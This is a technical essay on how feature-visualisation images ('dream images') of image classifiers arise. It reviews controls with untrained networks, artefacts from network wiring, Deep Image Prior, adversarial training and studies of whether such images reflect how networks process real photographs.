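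An untrained network is harder to use as a control for dream images than for saliency maps. Channels acquire their roles in training, so a channel that detects fur has no counterpart in an untrained network. Researchers therefore have to compare many pictures from each network instead of matched pairs. Random weights can also make the gradients much larger or smaller, so a step size that suits the trained network may barely change the picture in the untrained one.

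The control also keeps the researchers' rules. With the Gaussian prior described earlier, a linear unit with random weights w gives the picture Σw, which is noise with its low frequencies strengthened, so it looks like clouds. The clouds come from the prior, and a trained network's pictures may contain them for the same reason.

### What untrained networks produce

Some regular patterns can arise without training. *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) cites a 2011 proof that certain convolutional networks with pooling, which merges neighbouring activations, favour particular frequencies even with random weights.

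Stripes in a dream image are weak evidence of learning, because even a single random filter can produce them. Suppose a filter subtracts from each pixel value the value two pixels to its right, and the target is DeepDream's layer target, half the sum of the squared activations. If the picture's overall contrast is fixed, the picture that maximizes the target is a wave that repeats every four pixels. Values two pixels apart are then always opposite, so their difference is twice the size of either one, and no other wave scores as high. A different random filter would usually have a different best frequency, but the picture would still be stripes. Eyes and snouts would be much harder to explain this way.

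In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (2021), Baradad, Wulff and colleagues made feature visualisations with an untrained ResNet50, following the procedure from *Feature Visualization*. They made a second set with a ResNet50 trained on "dead leaves", pictures covered in random circles, triangles and rectangles. They wanted cheap training data, so they judged the pictures by how much other networks learned from them. For their large-scale test, they chose from the best performers of each type and used the dead-leaves set rather than the untrained one.

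In that test, each network first learned from one set of unlabeled pictures. A linear classifier then used the network's activations to sort photographs into ImageNet's thousand classes.

| What the network learned from | Correct classifications |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 4.4% |
| Dead-leaves pictures | 20.0% |
| Dream images from a network trained on dead leaves | 28.5% |
| ImageNet photographs | 67.5% |

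The dream images were more useful than the pictures their own network had learned from. That network had never processed a photograph, so the extra 8.5 percentage points could come from its wiring. But the procedure from *Feature Visualization* also balances frequencies as in natural images and uses colour correlations measured on photographs. Baradad and colleagues found that image sets with colours closer to ImageNet's tended to give better results. If they kept the colour rule, some of the gain may come from photographs. Repeating the test without the colour and frequency rules would help to separate these explanations.

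### Checkerboards from the wiring

The wiring can also add unwanted patterns. Many networks shrink a picture by moving each filter more than one pixel at a time, an operation called strided convolution. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. It therefore covers pixels 3 and 5 twice, but pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once.

Suppose that every weight is 1 and that raising any output by 1 raises the target by 1. The gradient along the row is then 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on. In two dimensions the counts multiply:

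| | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Row 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Row 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Each step of the search changes some pixels four times as much as others nearby, in a grid pattern that the target doesn't require. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and move four pixels at a time, so either two or three filter positions cover each pixel along a row. Real weights partly cancel one another, which makes the pattern less regular. But even with random weights, the gradient is typically larger at pixels covered by more positions.

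Max pooling has a similar effect. It keeps only the largest activation in each small block, often two by two. During backpropagation, the position of that activation receives the whole gradient and the others receive none. *Feature Visualization* illustrates how each strided convolution or pooling step adds such a pattern to the size of the gradient.

These patterns come from the network but not from anything it learned, so they should also appear in an untrained control. Random shifts help average out these patterns and other fine noise.

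### Textures from random filters

The most thorough experiments with random weights concern texture synthesis. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) introduced the original method, which starts from white noise and changes it until its Gram matrices, the tables of how strongly pairs of channels are active together, match those of a reference picture. Given a photograph of pebbles, the method produces a new picture of pebbles in a different arrangement. Gatys and colleagues used a trained VGG-19 and reported that random weights produced only noise.

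Two teams later synthesized textures successfully with random weights. He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, used VGG-19's architecture with random weights and judged the textures almost indistinguishable from those of the trained network, though the trained network did slightly better on neatly arranged textures. Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters*, needed only one layer. Random filters did as well as or better than filters derived from photographs, and a version with filters of eight sizes often rivalled the trained VGG-19.

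Both teams suspect that the original attempt failed for technical reasons. He and colleagues blame the relative weights it gave to different layers. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues think the search may have stopped too early, so they multiplied the quantity to be minimised by ten million. The first untrained control had made training look necessary when it wasn't. A failed control is convincing only if the researchers have tried to make the untrained network work.

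Some algebra suggests why random filters are enough. Leave out the rule that replaces negative totals with zero, and let C be the table of how pairs of pixel values vary together within small patches of the reference picture. If the rows of W are the filters, the Gram matrix is

G = WCWᵀ.

Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues tested one network with 363 random filters, each 11 pixels wide, 11 high and three colours deep. Each filter has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, so W is square, and it is almost certainly invertible because the filters are random. We can then calculate C exactly from G. With any other 363 independent filters of this size, trained or random, a generated picture that matches the reference's G must also have the same C. Once the rule for negative totals is included, the filters matter more and the match captures more than C, but the numbers to be matched still come from the reference.

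He and colleagues conjecture that deep visualisation succeeds mainly because of the network's structure rather than its training. Their evidence supports this for tasks that copy a reference picture, but activation maximisation usually has no reference to copy, so the result doesn't apply to it directly. VITAL, however, matches activations to those of 50 photographs. If its procedure still produced a recognisable ostrich with a random-weight network, most of the likeness would come from the photographs.

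He and colleagues also reconstructed photographs from the activations that each photograph produced in a single layer. The random network did better than the trained one, especially for high layers. From the fifth pooling layer, the trained VGG rarely reproduced even the contours, probably because training makes a classifier discard details that don't help it classify. The main random network had a small advantage, because for each layer the researchers drew several sets of random weights and kept the set that best reconstructed a photograph of a monkey. But random weights without this selection also beat the trained network on the photograph of a girl for which the researchers report results from all three networks.

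### Deep Image Prior

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, tested how much the wiring of an image generator contributes by itself. They gave an untrained convolutional generator f a fixed block of noise z and adjusted its weights θ until its output matched one picture x₀:

θ* = arg min ‖f_θ(z) − x₀‖².

The generator had about two million weights and could eventually reproduce almost any picture, including noise. But it matched a photograph much faster than it matched white noise or the same photograph with its pixels scrambled. So when the target image x₀ is a noisy photograph, stopping training early gives a cleaner version of it, even though the generator hasn't been trained on any other picture.

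The team also used the method to enlarge small pictures fourfold. On one standard set, a simple formula that interpolates between pixels scored 28.4 decibels for closeness to the true picture. The untrained generator scored 29.9, and a network trained for the task scored 32.1. The wiring thus provided a gain over the formula about two fifths as large as the trained network's, although the two networks also differed in design.

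Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, attribute the effect to the order in which the generator matches frequencies. Suppose, for illustration, that each step removes 10 per cent of the remaining error in the low frequencies and 0.1 per cent in the high ones. After 50 steps, the generator has matched 99.5 per cent of the low frequencies but only 5 per cent of the high ones. After 5,000 steps, it has also matched 99 per cent of the high ones, including the noise. The number of steps therefore controls how smooth the image is.

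Two further results suggest that this prior is quite simple. Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior*, show that as the number of channels grows, the prior approaches a Gaussian one in which the relation between two pixels depends only on their relative position. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) describes a similar effect in a much simpler generator whose trainable filters are all one pixel wide. Such a prior can favour smooth regions and repeated textures, but it holds no information about specific objects such as dogs or pagodas. Ulyanov and colleagues don't expect their method to fill in a large missing part of a face.

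The wiring in these experiments belongs to a generator, which draws the picture, so the results don't show that a classifier's wiring makes dream images look natural. In ordinary activation maximisation, the search changes the pixels directly, and the classifier's wiring affects the picture only through the gradient, where it can add checkerboards. Ulyanov and colleagues used their generator as a prior when they reconstructed photographs from AlexNet's activations. The results were much clearer than with a total variation penalty, but the improvement came from the generator's wiring.

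One way to test the network's contribution is to remove the network and keep the prior, as Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) did in *Readout Representation*. They first added noise to a network's activations and tried to recover the original photograph, using Deep Image Prior to reduce artefacts. In the lower layers of VGG-19, the recovered pictures had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the photographs even when the noisy activations had a correlation of only 0.3 with the originals. To check whether the prior was removing the noise by itself, they repeated the test directly on pixels, without a network, and recovery tolerated much less noise. When they kept the network and removed the prior, the results were similar to those of the first test. The prior alone therefore can't explain the recovery. The equivalent control for a dream image would be to run the search with all its rules but no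 target.

### Training on different photographs

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can show that learning mattered, but not which photographs or labels were responsible. The best-known comparison of training data comes from Google's 2015 pictures. In a cloudy sky, a network trained mostly on animals produced creatures that Mordvintsev and colleagues labelled "Admiral Dog", "Pig-Snail", "Camel-Bird" and "Dog-Fish". A network trained on MIT's Places photographs produced buildings. The second group of pictures is labelled "Places205-GoogLeNet", which suggests that the two networks had similar architectures, so the difference in content very probably comes from training.

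The published pictures aren't a controlled comparison, though. The animal pictures started from clouds, while the Places network started from noise or, in the later post by Mordvintsev and colleagues, from a rocky landscape. A fair test, which the released code made easy, would run both networks on the same clouds, with equivalent layers and the same number of steps.

The many dogs in DeepDream pictures also plausibly come from the training data. ImageNet's standard list of 1,000 classes includes 118 breeds of domestic dog. At roughly 1,300 photographs per class, dogs account for about 150,000 photographs, or 12 per cent of the collection. Animals make up 398 of the classes, so if the network that produced the cloud pictures was trained on this list, it was an exaggeration to describe its training images as "mostly" animals.

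The dogs could be due to the number of dog photographs or to the labels. Telling a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier requires finer details of fur and ears than recognising a dog does. To separate these causes, researchers could train a second network on the same photographs with a single label for all 118 breeds. If dogs became much rarer in its dream images, the labels would explain much of the effect.

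Baradad and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by training networks with the same architecture on different sets of synthetic pictures, then visualising the same two layers of each by the same procedure. The network trained only on upright squares responded only to horizontal and vertical structure, while other sets led to various complex patterns. Since only the training pictures differed, they are the most likely cause of the difference in patterns. The researchers judged the patterns by eye, but the absence of slanted lines is easier to judge than most features of a dream image.

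### The dumbbells with arms

Mordvintsev and colleagues' pictures of dumbbells included weightlifters' arms. They concluded from this that the network had "failed to completely distill the essence of a dumbbell" and suggested that it might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm. That suggestion was a guess, and they don't report checking the training photographs.

The arms probably come from the network. The only prior the post describes, a correlation between neighbouring pixels, contains no information about arms. The network could have learned to use arms as a clue even if many dumbbells in the training photographs lay on the floor. Suppose that 60 per cent of dumbbell photographs show an arm, compared with 5 per cent of all other photographs. An arm then multiplies the odds of "dumbbell" by twelve, so a search for the highest score would be likely to include one.

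The simplest check is to count how many of the training photographs of dumbbells also show arms. This would test the guess about what the network was shown, but not whether the network relies on arms. To test that, researchers could erase the arms from real photographs and measure how far the dumbbell score falls. They could also retrain the network after adding many photographs of dumbbells without arms. If the arms then disappeared from the dream images, that would be strong evidence that the original photographs caused them.

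*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* gives a similar example with somewhat better evidence. A classifier was saved every 10,000 training steps, and the same generator was used to visualise its units each time. Early pictures for "swimming trunks" showed people against a blue ocean, but by about 300,000 steps they had gradually changed to show the garment itself. The generator and training photographs stayed the same, so apart from chance variation between runs, the change must come from the classifier's weights. An incidental clue in a dream image, such as the ocean here, may therefore reflect too little training rather than a lack of suitable photographs.

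The same team trained classifiers on only 10 and 25 per cent of ImageNet. These networks classified 20.2 and 31.5 per cent of new photographs correctly, compared with 57.4 per cent for the well-trained network. Their pictures were worse but still recognisable. The researchers take this as a sign that the generator isn't too closely fitted to a well-trained classifier. But the generator may make the pictures recognisable even when the classifier has learned little. Testing the same generator with a random-weight classifier would help to decide between these explanations.

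### Training against small changes

Changing the training method can remove much of the need for rules about natural images. In adversarial training, the program first looks for a small change to each training photograph that raises the classifier's error as much as possible. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed photograph. If L is the error for photograph x with label y, and δ is a change no larger than ε, training aims for

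min over θ of the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Suppose a linear classifier has to tell dogs from cats using two patterns in a picture. A broad pattern averages 10 for dogs and −10 for cats, with a standard deviation of 10. A fine pattern averages 0.5 and −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the patterns vary independently in a bell-shaped distribution, the best weight for each is proportional to its average for dogs divided by its variance, which gives 10/100 = 0.1 for the broad pattern and 0.5/0.01 = 50 for the fine one. A search for a dream image of a dog, with a simple limit on contrast, then produces an image that is almost entirely fine pattern.

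If an adversary can change each part by up to 1, the broad pattern of a typical dog falls only from 10 to 9, but its fine pattern falls from 0.5 to −0.5, which is typical of a cat. The fine pattern is now useless, so adversarial training gives it a weight of zero. The "dog" picture then contains only the broad pattern, without any added rule about smoothness. However, the adversarially trained classifier is wrong about 16 per cent of the time on unaltered pictures, while the original is almost never wrong.

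Engstrom, Santurkar and colleagues drew attention to this effect in real networks in 2019. *Sensory Optimization* (2019) reproduces pictures for "dog", "bird" and "insect" from an adversarially trained ResNet. These resemble the animals, but the "bell pepper" picture that Nguyen and colleagues made with the ordinary CaffeNet and no prior was unrecognisable.

These two cases differ in more than the training method. The networks have different architectures, and the animal pictures started from random images drawn from a Gaussian distribution fitted to training photographs. These starting images already have the colours and smoothness of photographs, and if a separate distribution was fitted for each class, they would also contain some of that class's typical layout. The search also kept each picture within a set distance of its starting image. A stricter test would train the same ResNet both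 ways, then use the same starting images and search method for each.

If that test gave the expected result, the recognisable animals would count as a contribution of the network, because only the weights would have changed. But the researchers' assumptions would still be present, because in choosing ε and how to measure the size of a change, they decide which differences between pictures the network should ignore. They make a similar decision when they add a smoothness penalty to the search. The pictures would also be evidence only about the adversarially trained network. An ordinary classifier may rely heavily on the fine patterns that this one has learned to ignore.

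### Dividing the credit

Researchers could change both the network and the starting image, and measure the animal content of each finished picture on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Starts from a cloud photograph | Starts from noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on animals | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Network trained on places | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The highest and lowest values differ by 0.8. The network's share of that difference depends on which ingredient changes first. With the places network and noise as the starting point, switching to the animal network adds 0.4, and then switching from noise to clouds adds another 0.4. If the switch to clouds comes first, it adds only 0.1, and the animal network then adds 0.7.

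Averaging over both orders gives the network (0.4 + 0.7)/2 = 0.55 and the starting image (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25. This is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players. The two amounts add up to 0.8, so the network's share is 69 per cent.

The calculation is correct, but the percentage depends on choices unrelated to the finished picture. The clouds add 0.4 with the animal network and 0.1 with the other, so 0.3 of the total appears only when the animal network and the clouds are combined. The Shapley value splits this 0.3 equally between them by convention.

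The network's share also depends on the baseline. It rises to 78 per cent if researchers replace the places network with an untrained one that produces no animal content from either start. Researchers could also set a threshold on the original scale and score each picture as either containing an animal or not.

| Comparison | Network | Starting image | Network's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places network as the baseline | 0.55 | 0.25 | 69% |
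| Untrained network as the baseline | 0.70 | 0.20 | 78% |
| Places network, an animal counts from 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Places network, an animal counts from 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The last two rows use exactly the same pictures but different thresholds. At 0.6, only the picture the animal network made from clouds counts as showing an animal, so the network and the starting image share the credit equally. At 0.4, both of the animal network's pictures count and neither of the places network's does, so the network gets all the credit.

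Chance adds some uncertainty to these figures. If the content varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging 25 runs for each of the four combinations gives the network's effect of 0.55 a standard error of 0.04. More runs would make that estimate more precise, but researchers would still have to choose a baseline and a measure. The four averages are more informative than the percentage because readers can calculate the network's effect for each starting image from them.

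## Does the image show how the network treats real photographs?

Swapping the weights can show that an arch or a dog's ear in a dream image depends on what the network learned, but not that the network handles a photograph of an arch in the same way. For example, a search that limits only contrast gives a mostly high-frequency picture for the earlier linear unit with weights (1, 5), although the unit's response to photographs depends mainly on low frequencies.

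A dream image can also produce a much stronger response than an ordinary photograph. For the brain region associated with faces, Bladon and Bent found a picture that raised the predicted activity about four times as much as a portrait photograph did. They write that the model isn't treating the picture as a face "in any everyday sense", and that the search has found an input that activates the region more strongly than photographs can. The second claim goes further than their measurement, which compared the picture with one portrait and one line drawing. They converted both to grey, and repeated each for 64 identical frames because the model takes video as input.

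### Comparing a picture's path with a photograph's

Researchers can test whether a network processes dream images like photographs by comparing how the two activate the layers between input and output. If an image made for the "cat" output shows which features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the same units in those layers as a photograph of a cat. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Don't trust your eyes* on the classifier Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet.

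They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation. For each picture, the units of a layer are put in order from least to most active, and the correlation compares the two orders. If dᵢ is the difference between unit i's two ranks, n is the number of units and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

The result is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Here is an invented example with five units:

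| Picture | Activations | Correlation with the first cat |
|---|---|---|
| First cat photograph | 9, 7, 4, 2, 0 | 1 |
| Second cat photograph | 6, 8, 3, 2, 1 | 0.9 |
| Aeroplane photograph | 8, 0, 5, 3, 2 | 0.4 |
| Dream image for "cat" | 30, 45, 60, 5, 10 | 0.5 |

The dream image's activations are much larger than the others, but this has no effect on the correlation because only the order matters.

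A value of 0.5 is hard to interpret alone, since even a cat and an aeroplane reach 0.4 in this example. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled the results so that the baseline for photographs of different classes is 0 and the baseline for photographs of the same class is 1. The dream image above would score (0.5 − 0.4)/(0.9 − 0.4) = 0.2.

The researchers chose ten classes at random and made ten dream images for each with the method from *Feature Visualization*. They left out photographs that the network misclassified and compared only a sample of the possible pairs, because they estimated that comparing every pair would take about 1,800 years. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the dream images scored close to zero, meaning that a photograph's activations were about as similar to those of a dream image for its own class as to those of photographs from other classes. The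 score rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same overall result.

The rise in scores near the top is weaker evidence of similar processing than it looks. The search raises the class output directly, so the last layers have to respond somewhat as they do to photographs of the class. The low scores in earlier layers are more informative, especially in the middle layers, where other researchers have described units for parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good picture could differ from photographs in fine detail, but they argue that it should still activate the units for parts such as paws.

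Ordinary unfamiliarity isn't enough to explain why the dream images score badly. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by recalculating the baselines with two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of the same classes, on which standard classifiers are roughly 10 to 15 per cent less accurate. NINCO contains only things outside ImageNet's classes. In all but the last few layers, two photographs of the same kind of thing from either set still had more similar activations than a photograph and a dream image did. Geirhos and colleagues leave open the possibility that dream images are much further from the training photographs than NINCO is. Sketches and cartoons of cats would make a harder comparison.

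One reason to be cautious about the low scores is that the correlation compares activations position by position. The largest layer has 802,816 values, from 64 channels at 112 by 112 positions. If an eye is in the top left of one picture and the bottom right of another, the same channel can respond equally strongly to both and still lower the correlation. Pairs of photographs are probably less affected, because photographers tend to put the subject near the middle, while many dream images repeat it across the frame. Comparing each channel's total activation across all positions would remove this effect.

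The correlation also gives every unit in a layer equal weight, whether or not the unit affects the class output. Two shark photographs may correlate partly because both contain blue water. A dream image without water would then correlate less with them, even if the water made no difference to the "shark" score.

Still, the result is a serious problem for the claim that these pictures explain how a network processes photographs, at least for this network's class outputs. Geirhos and colleagues did not run the comparison on pictures made for channels in lower layers, where the search involves fewer layers and the scores might differ.

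### A unit that no photograph activates

A silent unit, which Geirhos and colleagues define as one that doesn't activate for any image in the training set, could still produce a dream image, but that image wouldn't show how the unit responds to training images. Suppose a unit computes max(0, w·x − 20), and w·x never exceeds 12 for a training photograph, so the unit's activation on those photographs is always zero. A search that follows w·x might still reach 50, where the activation is 30, and the finished picture could look as orderly as any other unit's.

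An orderly picture would be evidence of learned structure somewhere in the network, though not necessarily in this unit. If the channels in the layer below detect fur and eyes, even a unit with random weights could produce a picture made of fur and eyes. The unit's weights may also be left over from early in training. Once its activation is zero for every training photograph, its gradient is also zero, so it stops learning from them.

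Researchers could shuffle the silent unit's weights, leave the layers below unchanged, and generate a new picture. If it looked just as organised as the original, the organisation would probably come from the lower layers. In either case, the original picture would come from the network but would not show anything the unit does with the training photographs.

### What the highest and lowest points leave open

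Most units do respond to photographs, so their pictures could be informative about those responses. Geirhos and colleagues asked how informative such pictures are guaranteed to be. They assumed an ideal search that finds both the image with the highest activation and the image with the lowest. For a unit f, a viewer then knows four things:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max).

The viewer has to predict f(x) for some other image x. One safe guess is always halfway between the extremes, which can't be wrong by more than half the range:

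|f(x) − (f_max + f_min)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2.

According to the theorem, no method of reading the pictures can guarantee an error smaller than half the range for an arbitrary neural network. For every unit, there is another possible unit with exactly the same Φ for which the prediction is wrong by at least that much on some image.

The proof needs only two simple functions. Let the image be a single number x between 0 and 1, and let

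f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) and f₂(x) = min(1, 2x).

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| f₂(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

f₁ is flat and then climbs, while f₂ climbs and then stays flat. Both have a lowest point at x = 0 and a highest point at x = 1, so a viewer who knows only those points can't tell them apart. At x = 0.5, one function is at its minimum and the other is at its maximum, so the viewer can't tell whether the activation there is high or low, and any prediction must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

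The example doesn't depend on the flat parts of the functions, which would let a search with several starts find more than one point where f₂ reaches its maximum. If f₁ rises slightly to 0.01 at x = 0.5 and f₂ rises to 0.99 there, each function has only one highest and one lowest point, and a prediction can still be wrong by 0.49. Extra pictures would help in this case, because a diversity method that accepts anything above 90 per cent of the maximum would find a wide range of images for f₂ and a narrow one for f₁. But it wouldn't distinguish functions that differ only at lower activations.

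Prediction becomes possible if the viewer already knows enough about the kind of function. Geirhos and colleagues give these results:

| What the viewer knows about f | Can they predict f(x)? | Can they tell which extreme f(x) is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It never falls (or never rises) as the inputs increase | No | No |
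| It is convex, so its graph never bulges above a straight line between two of its points | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that even an approximate prediction isn't guaranteed. Convexity helps a little, because it may reduce the unavoidable error to a quarter of the range. In the example, if the slope can't exceed 1, a function that goes from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 has to be a straight line, so every value is known. If the limit is 2, both f₁ and f₂ are possible again.

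Erhan and colleagues could read a linear unit's weights directly from its picture because they fixed the image's overall magnitude, which makes the search show how much each pixel matters. The theorem's result for weighted sums is different because it lets each pixel vary freely between 0 and 1, and the picture then shows only which way to push each one. With two pixels, for example, suppose the highest activation is 1 at (1, 0) and the lowest is 0 at (0, 1). Both x₁ and 1 − x₂ fit these facts, but at (1, 1) they give 1 and 0.

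Geirhos and colleagues note that adding a penalty could make prediction reliable for such functions. This rule, chosen by the researcher, would make the picture more informative about the unit. No comparable result is known for deep networks.

### Guarantees and typical networks

The theorem shows what could happen with some network, but trained networks might avoid the bad cases. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that they analyze the worst case, but argue that f₁ and f₂ are so simple that training could easily produce functions like them, and that many similar pairs exist. They leave open how often training does, because answering that would require a much better theory of what networks learn.

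In prediction experiments, people have done better than chance with dream images. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction with their argument, since a viewer who is right about one function will be wrong about another with the same extremes. They are right, but the second function is a practical problem only if trained networks contain units like it. If such units are rare, people's predictions could be fairly reliable, though not guaranteed. Viewers currently can't tell in advance which kind of unit they are looking at.

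The theorem also doesn't justify replacing dream images with the photographs that activate a unit most. Those photographs would pass the path comparison, but they too show only the top of the unit's activation range, and Geirhos and colleagues say that someone could construct a network for which such photographs are misleading.

If simple functions are easier to predict, people should find units with simpler behaviour easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1, using scores from an earlier study of how well people could tell which photographs activated each unit. For each unit, they started searches from 20 photographs that already activated it strongly, ran each search for 512 steps, and measured the angle between the gradients of successive steps. A small angle means the search is moving in a nearly straight line, as it would for a linear unit.

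Smaller angles went with better human scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36 (p = 0.001). This is a weak correlation, accounting for only about 13 per cent of the variation in the ranks. It appeared only for the first few steps of the search and faded when the researchers included the whole search. A second measure, the distance of the search path from a straight line between its start and end, had almost no relation to the scores (0.02, p = 0.86). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. It would be more convincing if they had chosen the first few steps before looking at the results for other lengths, but they don't say that they did.

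Someone with access to a network can also deliberately alter it so that its visualisations are misleading but it still classifies photographs almost as before.

### Causes and correlates

Geirhos and colleagues still call feature visualisation a useful tool, but they recommend it for finding ideas about what a unit does, not for confirming them. They also recommend looking at real photographs alongside the visualisations and running the path comparison on every new method.

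However, an image that passes that comparison can still mislead. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues argued that optimisation can separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely tends to appear with the cause. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a training set in which every cow stands on grass, and a unit that responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of cows on grass would pass their check without showing that the cows are irrelevant to the unit. A picture of plain grass would better show what the unit responds to, but it might score lower because it doesn't activate the other units that respond to cows in the photographs.

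A low score can therefore mean either that a picture activates the network in a strange way or that it leaves out things that usually appear with the cause. Erasing the cows or the grass from real photographs would show which is true, as with the dumbbells and the arms.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) is an example of exploratory use. A probe is a direction in a layer's activations that researchers choose to represent a concept, such as "boat". The paper compared probes made by training a classifier to probes made from segmentation, which marks the part of a photograph that an object covers. It used activation maximisation, starting from random images, to search for pictures whose activations pointed in each probe's direction. The pictures for the segmentation probes had boats with less water, cars with fewer roads and horses with less grass or hay than those for the classifier probes.

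This suggests that the classifier probes had picked up more of the background. The probes are a likely source of the difference because the same search method produced both sets of pictures, but the evidence is a visual comparison of six concepts. Erasing the water from photographs of boats and measuring each probe's response would test this explanation.

### Starting from a photograph

In *Feature Accentuation*, the penalty on distance from the starting photograph x₀ is a way to keep the network's processing close to normal throughout the search. The method maximises

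a(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖,

where h gives the activations of a chosen layer, τ is a random crop with added noise, and λ sets how strongly the method holds the picture to the photograph. Each step averages over 16 such transformations, and each one changes the picture and the photograph in the same way. The purpose is to explain why a particular photograph activates a unit, by exaggerating whatever in it has that effect.

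The paper repeats the path comparison using Pearson correlation instead of ranks. Ordinary feature visualisations again did badly. On average, the accentuated photographs' activations were more similar to those of real photographs of the class than the real photographs' activations were to each other. The paper calls such images "supernatural".

Exaggeration can give an altered photograph a higher score than real ones by making it more typical of its class than most of them are. Suppose a photograph's activations are the sum of a part common to the class and an individual part, and both parts vary equally. The correlation between two photographs of the same class is then 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If the method doubles the common part of one photograph, its correlation with another rises to 2/(√5 × √2), or about 0.63.

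Much of the similarity to photographs is built into the method. The search begins with a photograph, and the penalty keeps one layer's activations close to the photograph's. If the penalty's weight, λ, were so high that the image never changed, the result would pass the test without explaining anything. The penalty appears to matter more than the starting photograph, because with λ = 0 the pictures drifted towards ordinary feature visualisations. With a very high λ, they scored well in early layers but worse in later ones, and values in between gave the best results. VITAL, the method by Görgün and colleagues, should also have an advantage in this comparison, because it matches activations to those of real photographs.

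Researchers have done a similar check on brains. *NeuroVolve* (2025) started with photographs that produced a near-average response and changed them to raise or lower the response of chosen brain regions. The researchers then used a scanner to compare how 378 regions responded to these images and to natural ones. They found differences in 78 regions for the images meant to raise the response and in 84 for those meant to lower it. Most regions showed no detectable difference, though that doesn't prove their responses were the same.

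Natural-looking processing can still give a wrong explanation of a photograph. *Feature Accentuation* includes a photograph of an iguana altered to raise the classifier's "school bus" score. A viewer could conclude that the classifier had detected something like a school bus in the original, but "school bus" was among the outputs that the photograph suppressed most. A small change can mislead in the other direction, because a photograph that already shows the feature perfectly would hardly change.

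The proposed remedy is to show the changes only where a saliency map marks the original photograph as important for the target. The method scales the maps across many photographs, so a picture with nothing relevant in it can show no visible changes. The result then also depends on the saliency method, and some saliency methods give nearly the same map for a network with random weights as for a trained one.

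The researcher chooses the photograph, λ, the layer, the crops and the saliency method, all of which affect what appears. The paper's conclusion describes the explanations as "exclusively attributable to the scrutinized model", which is true only in the sense that no second model takes part in the search.

The method seems most useful for suggesting why a classifier made a mistake. When the classifier labelled a barber's shop as a truck, the accentuated photograph suggested that the classifier had mistaken a wrinkled curtain for the truck's side. It also labelled a photograph of archery as a chainsaw, apparently because the arrows' orange tips looked like a handle and their grey shafts like a blade. These are plausible guesses about particular photographs, and they are easy to test by covering the curtain or the arrows and running the classifier again.

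## Can people learn from these images what a network will do?

Since 2020, several teams have tested whether people who study the pictures made for a unit can predict how it will respond to photographs they haven't seen.

### What a correct prediction shows

These experiments also test where a picture's content comes from. Suppose a prior is so strong that the search produces the same picture, a dog on a lawn, for every unit in a network. That picture can't help a viewer predict whether a particular unit responds more to a photograph of a zebra or one of a teapot, because nothing in the picture depends on that unit.

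Successful predictions show that some information about the unit reached the picture, but not how much of the picture it accounts for. If a generator draws an elaborate landscape and the unit determines only whether the sky is red or blue, viewers might predict perfectly from the sky alone. Failed predictions are harder to interpret, because the prior may have supplied everything, or people may be unable to read what the network supplied. For example, the noise from an unrestricted search depends heavily on the network's weights, but it probably wouldn't help anyone predict what the network will do.

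People can guess correctly even without dream images, so the useful measure is how much the images improve their accuracy. A stricter test would give the comparison group images made for a different unit, because any dream image might teach viewers something general, such as that networks respond to textures.

### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well people could tell which images activate a given channel of GoogLeNet. In each trial, a participant saw two ImageNet photographs, one that activated the channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the strongly activating one. In two conditions, participants also saw 18 reference pictures for the channel, nine for high activation and nine for low. These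 were dream images made with the 2017 recipe in one condition and photographs in the other. In a third condition, participants saw no reference pictures.

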